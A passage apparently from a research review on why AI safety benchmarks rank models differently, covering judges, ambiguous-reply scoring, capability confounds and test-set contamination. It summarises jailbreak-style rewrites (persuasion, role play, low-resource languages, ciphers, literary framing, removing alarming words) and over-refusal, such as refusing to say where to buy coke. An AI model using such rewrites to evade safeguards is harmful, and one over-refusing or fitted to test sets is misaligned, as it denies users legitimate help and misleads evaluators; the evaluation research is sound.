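On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any ranking of the three models by choosing the settings. On TruthfulQA, part of the instability comes from switching between scoring rules that arguably measure different things. The highest flip rate falls to 36.1% when the program only reads written answers, and to zero when it only compares probabilities.

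The *SafetyRepro* abstract on the conference page also lists quantization, storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The main experiment used only 4-bit models. In a small side experiment with 16-bit models, the three models ranked in the same order in 17 of 18 comparisons.

The paper's formal proposition covers only the tested combinations. Under it, the flip rate for two models is above zero if and only if at least two of those combinations rank them in strictly opposite orders. If the rate is zero, some combinations may still give ties. A reversal by one question also counts the same as a reversal by fifty. This matters here because the three models are similar in size and each benchmark had fewer than 300 questions, so small changes in their answers could reverse the order.

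None of the five benchmarks mainly tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so these flip rates don't apply directly to HarmBench or SORRY-Bench. They are more relevant to HELM Safety, which includes BBQ and XSTest. Li, Fan and Zhuang also ran Qwen2.5 7B through three popular testing packages at matching settings, and its BBQ scores differed by up to 22.7 points. The packages score answers differently, so two published BBQ figures may not be comparable even for the same model and stated settings.

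*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares the effects of changing settings and changing benchmarks. It tests models on four benchmarks, including one for sycophancy, inside four scaffolds, which are programs built around a model to organise its work. For the five models with complete results, the combination of model and benchmark was the largest source of variation, at about 59%, so the models' relative positions depended heavily on the benchmark. With so few models, the estimates of reliability are very uncertain, and their intervals include zero.

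### Scoring every prompt set with every judge

When each benchmark keeps its own judge, as in the eight-benchmark study, a low correlation could come from the judges as well as the prompts. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out how much this can matter. With one judge and unlimited items, the reliability of a benchmark can't exceed

σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model-by-judge))

where each σ² is the variance of that effect. More items don't help, because the same judge brings the same quirks to all of them. Anand tested the same nine judges on four sets of general chat prompts and estimated ceilings of 0.60 to 0.79. Without three judges that were weak, outdated or duplicated, the ceilings were 0.80 to 0.93.

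By the attenuation formula, two benchmarks with ceilings of 0.80 and unrelated judges would correlate at only about 0.80, even if their prompts measured the same attribute. Those ceilings apply to chat replies scored from 0 to 5, and a safety benchmark's ceiling could be higher or lower. The judges in the Bengali study agreed closely, which suggests the ceiling can be much higher when two strong models follow the same instructions.

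Having every judge score the replies to every prompt set separates the effect of the judges from the effect of the prompts. For HarmBench and AdvBench, this crossed design means grading both sets of replies once with HarmBench's judge and once with AdvBench's string match. If the two sets produce similar model rankings under a shared judge but different ones under their own judges, the judges caused the disagreement. If the rankings still differ under a shared judge, the cause is more likely to be the prompts. The shared judge should work on both sets, since a bad judge could create false agreement by making the same mistakes on each.

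Researchers can test how much rankings depend on the judge by rescoring existing replies, which takes fairly little work. *MJ* (2026), mainly a paper about attacks, scored replies to three prompt sets with three judges, including HarmBench's classifier, and found that the ranking of models by vulnerability stayed largely the same.

Gugg and colleagues also used a crossed design, but they report only the kappas between classifiers from it. They give model results only with each benchmark's own classifier. In those results, HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer rank 8 of the 10 pairs of models in the same order. Both disagreements involve Llama 2 7B, which is the safest model on HarmBench by 14 points but is behind Qwen2 7B and DeepSeek 7B on Do-Not-Answer by a point or less. The two benchmarks therefore rank these models similarly despite the classifiers' low agreement on single replies. Each model's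 rates under the other classifiers would show whether a shared judge brings the rankings closer.

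## Can a model rank as safe because it refuses too much or understands too little?

A program that answered every message with an apology would score 100% on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or any other set made up only of harmful requests, whichever judge graded it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for excessive refusal with 250 harmless questions that sound harmful and 200 harmful questions, each made by slightly editing a harmless one. If every question counts equally, the apologising program scores 44% on the full set, and a program that answers everything scores 56%.

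### Why a mixed set orders models differently

Let h be the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and f the share of harmless ones. A harmful-only benchmark reports h. XSTest, scored as a single set, reports

(200h + 250(1 − f)) / 450

Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful prompts and 30% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 95% and 5%. Model A scores four points higher on a harmful-only set, but B scores 95% to A's 83% on the mixed set.

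The harmless prompts usually determine the ranking, because models differ much more on them than on the harmful ones. When Wang and colleagues ran XSTest as a side check in their audit of agent-safety benchmarks, the models refused 83% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 0% to 60% of the harmless ones.

The original XSTest results show how easily a model's refusal rate on harmless questions can change. Meta's Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it replied that the request was illegal. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to what they call lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to particular words more than to the meaning of the question. Removing the model's system prompt cut full refusals to 14%. Adding a safety prompt to Mistral 7B raised full refusals of harmless questions from 0.8%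 to 9.6%, and also made the model refuse more of the harmful ones. A benchmark containing only harmful questions would record the second change as an improvement and miss the first.

XSTest, whose prompts were written by hand, soon became too easy for new models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing. One language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote them as harmless ones, and three others voted on whether the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts. The hard subset consists of about 1,000 that several leading models refused. A separate set of 600 harmful prompts identifies models that answer everything.

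The voting was imperfect. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of the approved prompts would still be harmful. That would be about 1,440 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the hard subset contains. A prompt that several leading models refuse is more likely than average to be harmful, so some of the refusals that OR-Bench counts as mistakes are probably correct.

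### Is there always a trade-off?

Among the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). Claude models refused the most of both, and Mistral models accepted most prompts. Consistent with this, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard in the eight-benchmark study. Newer models can show the same pattern. In *SSP-Bench*, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models score 98% to 99% on safety but answer only 78% to 84% of harmless borderline questions.

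*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across 21 models. Over-refusal ranged from 0.3% to 41%, but several models almost never complied with a harmful request, so the narrow range of compliance may partly explain the low correlation. Some models did badly on both measures, including Airavata, which refused 41% of the harmless prompts and complied with 12% of the harmful ones.

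The trade-off is therefore a tendency in some panels of models, but it is not inevitable. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biological risks, reports that the creators of the FalseReject dataset reduced over-refusal through further training without making models less safe. But over-refusal remains common in some fields. *Health-ORSC-Bench*, which tests 30 models, reports that safety-optimised models often refuse up to 80% of its hardest harmless health questions.

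Youden's J, defined as h − f, is one measure of how well a model tells the two kinds of prompt apart. It is 0 for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. *RefusalBench* (2026) applies it to biological research prompts and gets a different ranking from the one based on refusal rates. Grok 4.20 has a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 although it refuses about half as often. Kimi K2.6 refuses more than any other model tested, but its J is near zero, so it hardly distinguishes dangerous requests from ordinary ones.

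J weights h and f equally, which not everyone would accept. A developer worried about biological weapons might accept wrongly refusing ten students for every dangerous request blocked, while the developer of a homework assistant might not. Publishing h and f separately lets readers apply their own weights.

### Ten models from the same base

In a recent experiment, over-refusal and a lack of ability both affected the same safety scores. For *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents six days each to turn the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. A base model is trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse requests. The agents' task description didn't mention safety. Huang and colleagues then tested the ten new models, the base model and NVIDIA's own assistant version, which they call NVIDIA Instruct.

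FORTRESS pairs adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and other crimes with harmless counterparts. Seven of the ten models had lower risk scores on it than NVIDIA Instruct. The model trained by StepFun's Step 5 Preview had the lowest score, making it the safest of the ten by that measure. But it also refused 22.8% of the 500 harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA Instruct, so some of its lead may come from refusing indiscriminately.

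The results differ on StrongREJECT, which scores how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests. NVIDIA Instruct refused 99% of these requests. The models trained by Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 refused only 54%, 63% and 64%, and their harm scores were 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4.

The untrained base model refused 61% of requests, about as many as the Grok-trained model, but its harm score of 16.9 makes it look about twice as safe. Its harm score was lower because its answers were seldom useful when it didn't refuse. Its good FORTRESS score has a similar cause, since Huang and colleagues say it rarely answers coherently.

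### Replies that neither help nor refuse

Shaik and colleagues studied this problem in 26 small open models, from 124 million to 4 billion parameters. They ran each model on AIR-Bench 2024, SALAD-Bench, HELM's version of HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and BBQ. On all but BBQ, they used AIR-Bench's scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, with 0.5 for replies that the judge could call neither harmful nor safe. The ambiguity rate is the share of replies that score 0.5:

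AR = (number of replies scored 0.5) / N

A model's average score is therefore its share of safe replies plus half its ambiguity rate. A model that writes only gibberish could score 0.5, ahead of a competent model that refuses 40% of the requests and carries out the rest.

Counting a 0.5 as half safe is only a convention. An analyst who trusts only clear refusals could count it as 0, and one who worries only about harmful help could count it as 1. The table shows how this choice affects the ranks of four models on HarmBench. The shares come from Shaik and colleagues, and the ranks among the 26 models are calculated from those rounded shares.

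| Model | Harmful | Ambiguous | Safe | Place if 0.5 counts as 0 | Place as published | Place if 0.5 counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 2 | 1 | 1 (tied) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 5 (tied) | 7 | 19 (tied) |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 22 (tied) | 12 (tied) | 1 (tied) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 26 | 19 (tied) | 8 (tied) |

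GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with no safety training, is either tied for the safest model or among the worst five, depending on how ambiguous replies (labeled 0.5) are counted. Across all 26 models, the ranking that counts 0.5 as 0 has a correlation of about zero with the ranking that counts it as 1, although both use the same replies and labels.

Shaik and colleagues checked whether the choice of judge mattered by comparing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 405B on 16 of the models. They also tried several ways of counting the ambiguous replies, including leaving them out, and recorded how many places each model moved.

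| | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity rate, GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Ambiguity rate, Llama 3.1 405B | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Average range of places, GPT-4o | 7.44 | 0.75 |
| Average range of places, Llama 3.1 405B | 4.50 | 1.19 |
| One judge says harmful, the other safe | 4% | 11% |

The judges contradicted each other less often on HarmBench than on SimpleSafetyTests, but HarmBench's ranking was much less stable. More than half the replies on HarmBench were ambiguous, so the rule for counting them affects the ranking more than the judges' disagreements about clear cases do. The prompts in SimpleSafetyTests are blunt, and even a small model can usually either answer or refuse them.

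Shaik and colleagues found more ambiguous labels for prompts where the replies were less fluent and less related to the request. Models trained to follow instructions had fewer (r = −0.49), while the link with model size was weaker and not significant. A program trained on 20 of the models predicted which replies from the other six would be labeled ambiguous with about 80% accuracy after balancing the two classes. Shaik and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks partly measure whether a model writes well enough for a judge to classify its replies.

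Shaik and colleagues propose multiplying each average score by (1 − AR), which lowers GPT-2 Small's HarmBench score from 0.56 to 0.08. This removes the reward for gibberish. But any HarmBench reply that neither complies nor openly refuses can score 0.5, so the adjustment would also penalise a good model for answering a risky question with safe, general guidance, which *Health-ORSC-Bench* treats as desirable. The published labels can't separate such replies from gibberish, because nobody reviewed them by hand. Reporting the three shares, which Shaik and colleagues also recommend, avoids the problem.

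### Does ambiguity make the benchmarks disagree?

Among the 26 models, Gemma 2 2B does well on HarmBench, AIR-Bench and BBQ, while the Llama 3.2 models lead on SimpleSafetyTests. Llama 3.2 3B is 7th on HarmBench, 8th on AIR-Bench and 23rd on SALAD-Bench. GPT-2 Small is 5th on AIR-Bench, ahead of both Llama 3.2 models.

The rank correlation, calculated from the rounded averages, is 0.72 between AIR-Bench and HarmBench, 0.56 between HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, and 0.32 between AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench. SALAD-Bench may agree less with the other two because of its scoring. It uses a different judge, which gives a probability that a reply is unsafe, and Shaik and colleagues converted those probabilities to scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 using separate cut-offs for each model. The same probability could therefore earn different scores for different models.

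AIR-Bench and HarmBench still correlate at about 0.7 if ambiguous replies count as 0, and at about 0.8 if they count as 1, so ambiguity doesn't explain much of the disagreement between these two. More worryingly, they agree under both rules even though the rules produce unrelated rankings. Both benchmarks label most of GPT-2 Small's replies ambiguous, so it looks safe on both when those replies count as 1.

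These results may not apply to large models. When Shaik and colleagues plotted published AIR-Bench scores for models with at least 7 billion parameters, ambiguity was much lower. Several of the 26 small models are old or have no instruction training, and few companies would consider using them as assistants. The findings matter most for developers who put small models on phones and other devices, and for leaderboards that list weak and strong models together.

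A model can also get a lower safety score because it can't do the task. On BBQ, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B often wrote ordinary text instead of an answer letter, and its accuracy was close to zero. That score is weak evidence about its social biases.

### General capability

A broader worry is that safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named for the practice of presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, tested this on chat models. The paper combined each model's scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, using the direction along which the models' scores varied most. It then correlated that capability score with results on safety benchmarks.

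Some benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which rates how well a model's answers match human preferences, and 0.78 for GPQA, a set of hard science questions that researchers have used to study the oversight of AI systems. On HarmBench, more capable models tended to be slightly less safe, with correlations of −0.31, −0.43 and −0.28 under three kinds of attack.

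Only the −0.43 correlation is significantly different from zero at the 5% level, since the threshold with 26 models is about ±0.39. Weak models may also have resisted some attacks because they couldn't follow them, as an attack often hides the request in a long or complicated prompt. The panel included Llama 2 7B and a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5. These figures are for models under attack on HarmBench, and the correlation could be different for HELM's plain requests.

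The July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues shows that the link between a benchmark's scores and model capability can depend on how the scores are calculated. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks they tested, a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether each record is unsafe. They scored the same answers in several ways and compared each set of scores with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at 0.71 across 20 models. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe, correlated at only 0.16.

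R-Judge's official score has the same weakness as a harmful-only benchmark. It is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Here π is 0.527, so the constant answer scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored fell below that, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. Under balanced accuracy, the constant answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

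Their median correlation of 0.22 appears to include MMLU and GPQA alongside three safety scores, so it may not reflect agreement among the safety benchmarks alone. The correlations between the safety benchmarks are 0.30 for R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 for R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 for InjecAgent and AgentHarm. With only seven models, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64, which would have suggested that models that refuse harmful tasks also see danger in harmless records. The correlation between R-Judge's specificity and MMLU also shrank as more models were added, from 0.85 on the first nine.

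AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. It ranks Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models on GPQA, as the safest of 18. But Mistral Nemo, which scores even lower on GPQA, has one of the worst AgentHarm scores, and the rank correlation between the two tests is only about 0.1 (calculated from the audit's table). Over-refusal doesn't explain the AgentHarm ranking either. After adjusting for capability, the ranking's correlation with refusal of XSTest's harmless prompts is −0.01 across 17 models, though that is too few models to rule out a moderate link.

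AgentHarm agrees with StrongREJECT, another test of harmful compliance. After adjustment for MMLU and GPQA scores, AgentHarm results correlate at 0.72 with safety on StrongREJECT requests under three kinds of attack. The 95% interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), and the result covers only models that completed the AgentHarm tasks. Still, it suggests that two tests of the same behaviour can rank models similarly for reasons other than general knowledge.

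### When capability should count

A safety score can correlate with capability and still be valid. A model has to understand a disguised request to recognise that it is harmful, and it has to know that coke can be a drink to avoid refusing an innocent question about it. R-Judge tests whether models recognise danger in a record of events, so better-informed models should do better on it. Adjusting every safety score until it had no correlation with MMLU would exclude some of the ability that makes a model safe from what the scores measure.

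Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with how developers use the scores. If larger models do better on a benchmark anyway, a developer shouldn't present a higher score as the result of safety research, even when the new model is safer to use. A buyer choosing between two finished models instead needs to know how they behave, whatever the cause.

Inability is harder to defend as a form of safety, because the protection can disappear when someone improves the model, and it doesn't stop a more capable successor from helping. In a second round of *RSI Arena*, the agents trained their models further, using votes from people who had tried them. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash became more popular relative to NVIDIA Instruct, and its harm score on StrongREJECT rose from 2.6 to 24.5. A buyer might still reasonably count inability in a model's favour, since a model that tries to help with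 a crime and fails is less dangerous than one that succeeds.

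## Do rankings change with where the prompts come from and how they are worded?

Prompts can express the same harmful aim as a blunt command, a question in slang, or a page of background with an instruction at the end. These differences affect some models more than others, so two benchmarks that cover the same crimes and use the same judge can still rank models differently.

### Where the prompts come from

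| Source | Example | Typical wording | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers trying to provoke a model | Anthropic Red Team | Conversational and varied | Whatever the attackers thought of |
| Researchers writing by hand | HarmBench | Short commands, some with a supporting passage | Seven areas, guided by company policies |
| Language models working from laws and policies | AIR-Bench 2024 | Longer, with invented details | Everything the policies name |
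| Selections from earlier datasets, plus new requests | SORRY-Bench | Direct commands | 44 equal categories |
| Real users | WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M | Ordinary chat | Mostly everyday tasks |

Researchers who write requests by hand usually make them blunt, so that it is clear a safe model should refuse. Zeng and colleagues also wanted the harmful intent to be clear, but they had language models imitate writers of different ages and backgrounds and add details such as the finances of an invented loan applicant. Xie and colleagues instead phrased every base request as a command, to study style separately.

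Prompts written by a language model can be very repetitive. According to *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), AdvBench's 520 requests were generated by Wizard-Vicuna 30B, an uncensored open model. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) used a program that scores how similar two sentences are. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal number of school mathematics problems. Among HarmBench's standard requests, 84% were unique. A model with one weak spot can therefore lose many points on AdvBench for a single failure, which makes the score noisier than it would be with 520 distinct requests.

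Benchmarks that share prompts will tend to agree. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pooled 1,973 prompts from HarmBench, AdvBench, SORRY-Bench, StrongREJECT and OR-Bench and had 1,946 left after removing repeats, so word-for-word copying explains little of the agreement among those five. But 45 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests come from earlier collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench.

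Few of the main benchmarks use real traffic, partly because most of it is harmless. Models can behave differently on real traffic than on test prompts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model, Beam, that complies less with harmless test prompts on safety-related subjects. On 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, Beam refused 2.3%, compared with 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Its caution seems confined to sensitive subjects. WildChat's curators had removed toxic prompts, so these figures are weak evidence of which model best refuses harmful ones.

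### Uniform and model-specific drops

If every model does worse on a rewritten set, the new prompts may simply be harder. Apart from chance, the drop can change the ranking only if it is model-specific, meaning the prompts became harder for some models than for others, rather than uniform.

The number of percentage points lost is a poor guide to which kind has occurred. In the IRT formula, with discrimination set to 1 for every item,

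ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

where the left side, the log-odds of a safe reply, is simply the model's safety minus the item's difficulty. Suppose a rewriting raises the difficulty by 3. A model that gave safe replies 99% of the time falls to 83%, and one that gave them 90% of the time falls to 31%. The second model loses 59 points and the first only 16, yet the drop is uniform and the order stays the same.

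### SORRY-Bench in other styles

Xie and colleagues tested their 20 rewritings, which keep each request's aim, on eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mistral 7B. The table covers nine of the rewritings. Its averages and correlations are calculated from the published rates, and a positive change means models complied more.

| Rewriting | Average change in compliance | Range across models | Tau-b with the plain ranking |
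|---|---|---|---|
| Question | −0.04 | −0.13 to +0.02 | 0.91 |
| French | +0.05 | −0.01 to +0.08 | 0.91 |
| Slang | +0.01 | −0.11 to +0.12 | 0.84 |
| Uncommon dialect | +0.05 | −0.04 to +0.14 | 0.84 |
| Role play | +0.11 | −0.04 to +0.30 | 0.74 |
| Technical terms | +0.14 | +0.08 to +0.19 | 0.69 |
| Persuasion with evidence | +0.27 | 0.00 to +0.52 | 0.33 |
| Persuasion by logical appeal | +0.40 | +0.11 to +0.67 | 0.18 |
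| Malayalam | 0.00 | −0.58 to +0.55 | −0.40 |

Wording the prompts in technical terms came closest to lowering safety equally across models. All eight models complied more, by similar amounts. Four pairs of models changed places in the ranking, but the models in three of those pairs ended up within 0.04 of each other. Wording the prompts as questions, in slang or in French also left most of the ranking unchanged.

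The average change in compliance can be misleading. For Malayalam, a language of southern India, it was almost exactly zero, but the ranking partly reversed. Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two Llama models complied 21 to 55 points more often than in English. Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat complied 27 to 58 points less often, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the models' weak command of Malayalam. These three were the least safe models in English, or tied for least safe, but looked the safest in Malayalam.

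Persuasion changed the order for a different reason. GPT-4o was the fourth safest model on plain requests, with a compliance rate of 0.30, and the least safe under logical appeal, at 0.90. Mistral's rate rose only from 0.67 to 0.80. This is partly because Mistral had less room to get worse, but GPT-4o's increase is still more than four times as large in log-odds. A developer that tested only plain requests would have had no warning of GPT-4o's increase.

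Eight old models are not enough to determine how these styles affect current rankings. Xie and colleagues also collected human labels for replies to prompts in many of these styles, and a released version covers 31 models. However, its 7,200 labels amount to only about 12 per model per style, far too few to rank the models within each style.

### AIR-Bench's two variants

About two-thirds of AIR-Bench's prompts are rewrites of the others, either in an uncommon dialect or with an appeal to authority. Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models on all of them but combined the plain and rewritten prompts when reporting refusal by risk category. Their results therefore can't be used to compare how much the models complied with each version or whether their ranking changed.

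SORRY-Bench includes the same two methods, so its results suggest their likely effect. The dialect had little influence on the order of models, while the appeal to authority raised every model's compliance by at least 20 points. If AIR-Bench's prompts work similarly, a third of its score measures resistance to appeals to authority, which plain HarmBench requests don't contain. This may matter less for newer models, since AIR-Bench and HarmBench rank six recent ones in nearly the same order. The leaderboard publishes the prompts, replies and grades, so anyone could check.

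### Literary and philosophical rewriting

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop among recent models. DeepSeek V3.2 rewrote harmful requests from AILuminate in five styles borrowed from literature, philosophy and religion. Each rewritten prompt also gives the tested model an interpretation task. Three open models judged the replies by majority vote, and people settled the uncertain cases.

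Across 31 models, 3.8% of replies to the original requests were unsafe, compared with 55.1% of replies to the rewritten ones. The unsafe rate ranged from 36.8% for the least effective rewriting style to 64.7% for the most effective. The rate rose in every category of harm, so a change of subject can't explain the increase.

Galisai and colleagues publish each model's score only for the rewritten prompts, where the share of unsafe replies ranges from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. For three developers, readers can calculate the original rates by subtracting the published increases.

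| Developer | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 0.3% | 29.2% | 4.9 |
| Moonshot AI | 1.6% | 74.1% | 5.2 |
| Anthropic | about 3% | 16.7% | 2.0 |

Anthropic has the highest unsafe rate of the three on the original prompts and the lowest on the rewritten ones. The original rates are so low that a few different replies could change their order, and the log-odds for MiniMax are especially uncertain. But chance is unlikely to explain the 57-point gap between Anthropic and Moonshot on the rewritten prompts, and the unequal changes in log-odds suggest that rewriting reduces safety more for some models than for others.

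An earlier comparison supports the same conclusion. In Zhang's experiment with HarmBench's plain requests, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar rates of harmful replies. On the humanities prompts, Kimi's rate was 74.1% and Claude's was 9.2%. The two tests used different requests and judges as well as different styles, so the rewriting may not explain the whole gap.

Even so, the rewriting doesn't seem to change how models rank in general. In the analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark shares a factor with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refuse plain requests more readily also tend to do better on the humanities prompts. Their panel of models is much more varied than the 31 in the original paper, though, and two leading models could still swap ranks.

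The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Galisai and colleagues told DeepSeek to keep the harmful aim but report no separate check that it did. Their judges' instructions include the model's reply but not the request, and require uncertain cases to be labelled unsafe. A judge therefore can't tell whether a reply serves the original aim, and may count some harmless literary analysis as a failure.

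### Removing the conspicuous words

Golchin and Wetter argue that AdvBench and HarmBench are full of "triggering cues", expressions with such obviously bad connotations that real attackers would avoid them, such as "without getting caught". If models refuse mainly because of these expressions, the benchmarks overstate the models' safety.

To test this, they had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request without the cues while keeping its aim and details. GPT-4o described the original aim, and GPT-5.1 judged whether each reply served that aim and would work in practice. A reply to a rewritten request counted as unsafe only if it met both conditions, so a rewrite that lost the aim would have made the model look safer. They merged near-duplicates in AdvBench, then tested ten models on each set. The correlations are calculated from their published rates.

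| Set | Requests | Unsafe replies, original | Unsafe replies, rewritten | Tau-b between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% | 0.11 |
| HarmBench, standard requests | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% | 0.00 |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% | 0.32 |

None of the three correlations is significantly different from zero. On AdvBench and StrongREJECT, this is partly because most models fail almost none of the original requests, so their original ranking is unreliable. The original scores on HarmBench vary more, from 0.5% to 36%. A rough calculation that treats the requests as independent suggests that noise alone would lower a perfect correlation on HarmBench only to about 0.8.

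The tau-b of zero on HarmBench is due to two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tied as the safest on the original requests, with one unsafe reply each in 200, but were the two least safe after the rewriting, with 89% and 83% of replies unsafe. The rewriting made every model much less safe, but the other eight mostly kept their order (tau-b 0.59).

The experiment doesn't show that removing the alarming words caused the whole effect. The rewriting also took some requests out of their real-world setting, which could make a model more likely to comply even if the alarming words had stayed. GPT-5.1 both wrote the new prompts and judged the replies, so it might make the same mistakes in both steps about what counts as the same aim. However, Golchin and Wetter did compare its verdicts with those of human raters.

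Other evidence supports a more moderate version of their claim. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmless phrases from the harmful prompts used in safety training and found that the trained models often refused them. Refusals became less common as the wording moved further from the training prompts, so models learn some surface patterns along with the harmful content. But *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that harmful content predicted refusal more strongly than alarming words did, with coefficients of 5.12 and 2.20 in a logistic regression. Models appear to respond to both, and a benchmark full of alarming words can't separate the two effects.

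### The same subject from different sources

Unlike rewriting experiments, comparisons between published benchmarks usually don't hold the subject of the requests fixed, so a difference in subject is easy to mistake for a difference in source. Matching broad categories doesn't solve this problem. Within the security section of AIR-Bench, Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request about breaking into networks but only half of those about spear phishing, which is fraud using personalised messages. Two benchmarks could both report a "cybercrime" score and disagree about this model only because one contains more phishing requests. Category labels can also be misleading, as with the "Cyber Offence" score in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which covers intellectual property and privacy but has no category for hacking.

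Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all of SORRY-Bench's requests for advice in regulated fields. Yet Zeng and colleagues describe refusal of such requests on AIR-Bench as consistently low across their models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two benchmarks give opposite results even though the subject and the model are nearly the same.

AIR-Bench's prompts give more background, which may make refusal less likely. The scoring could also explain the difference, since only AIR-Bench requires an explicit refusal. Grading both sets of replies with the same judge would help tell which explanation is right.

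Mixing sources in one test set doesn't solve the problem unless each source covers each subject equally. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) gave the same 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, 132 from SORRY-Bench and 68 from real users in LMSYS-Chat-1M. One program sorted all the prompts into 14 categories. But the paper gave SORRY-Bench priority when choosing a core of ten prompts per category and used real users' prompts mainly to add to that core, so the two sources differ in their mix of subjects. A fair comparison would take equal numbers from both sources in each category.

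The subject of the prompts also affects the ranking when their source and style stay the same. On the humanities prompts, GPT-5.4 Mini has the third-lowest rate of unsafe replies overall, at 22.5%, ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 at 25.5%. On weapons alone, GPT-5.4 Mini's rate is 33.3% and Claude Haiku's is 8.9%. A buyer worried mainly about weapons would therefore choose Claude Haiku over GPT-5.4 Mini despite its higher average, although each model answered only about 45 weapons prompts.

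### What a model-specific drop leaves open

A model that falls much further than others when the wording changes may have learned to recognise typical test prompts rather than harm. Both Galisai et al. and Golchin and Wetter lean towards this explanation, but the drop alone doesn't rule out other causes.

A model may rank as less safe on reworded prompts because it understands them better than its rivals do. When Xie and colleagues put their requests into a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, GPT-4o complied with 46% of them and no other model complied with more than 3%. The others mostly wrote nonsense, which counts as a refusal. GPT-4o's apparent fall from fourth place to last happened largely because it was the only model that could read the requests. Ability probably matters less when prompts are rewritten in plain English, but the humanities prompts are long and difficult,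 and a weak model may fail to follow them.

Developers may also have different rules. One company may allow its model to discuss crime in fiction or literary analysis, while another may prefer it to decline. Rewording a request as fiction or literary analysis would then make the two models score differently, even if both understood the request equally well and neither had been trained on benchmark prompts. Whether the more permissive model is less safe depends on whether its answer would help someone commit the crime.

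Harmless prompts in the same style would help separate these explanations. If a model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, it can interpret the style and detect harm in it. If it answers both, it can interpret the style but either fails to detect the harm or complies despite detecting it. If it refuses both, it may be reacting to the strange wording, in which case its good score on the rewritten benchmark reflects over-refusal.

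## When does disagreement show that a model was fitted to one test set?

A model may rank higher on one benchmark than on another because its developer trained it on prompts from the first. This is plausible because HarmBench, AdvBench and AIR-Bench 2024 are public, so their prompts can end up in training text collected from the internet. Developers also train models on harmful requests to teach them to refuse, and they can easily take those requests from public benchmarks or write similar ones. A good safety score helps a company sell its model, and outsiders can't check the training data. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, warns that safety test sets may leak into the data developers use to align models, which could make the sets useless for measuring safety.

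Leaked test questions may already have distorted tests of ability. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones, which they take as a sign of memorisation.

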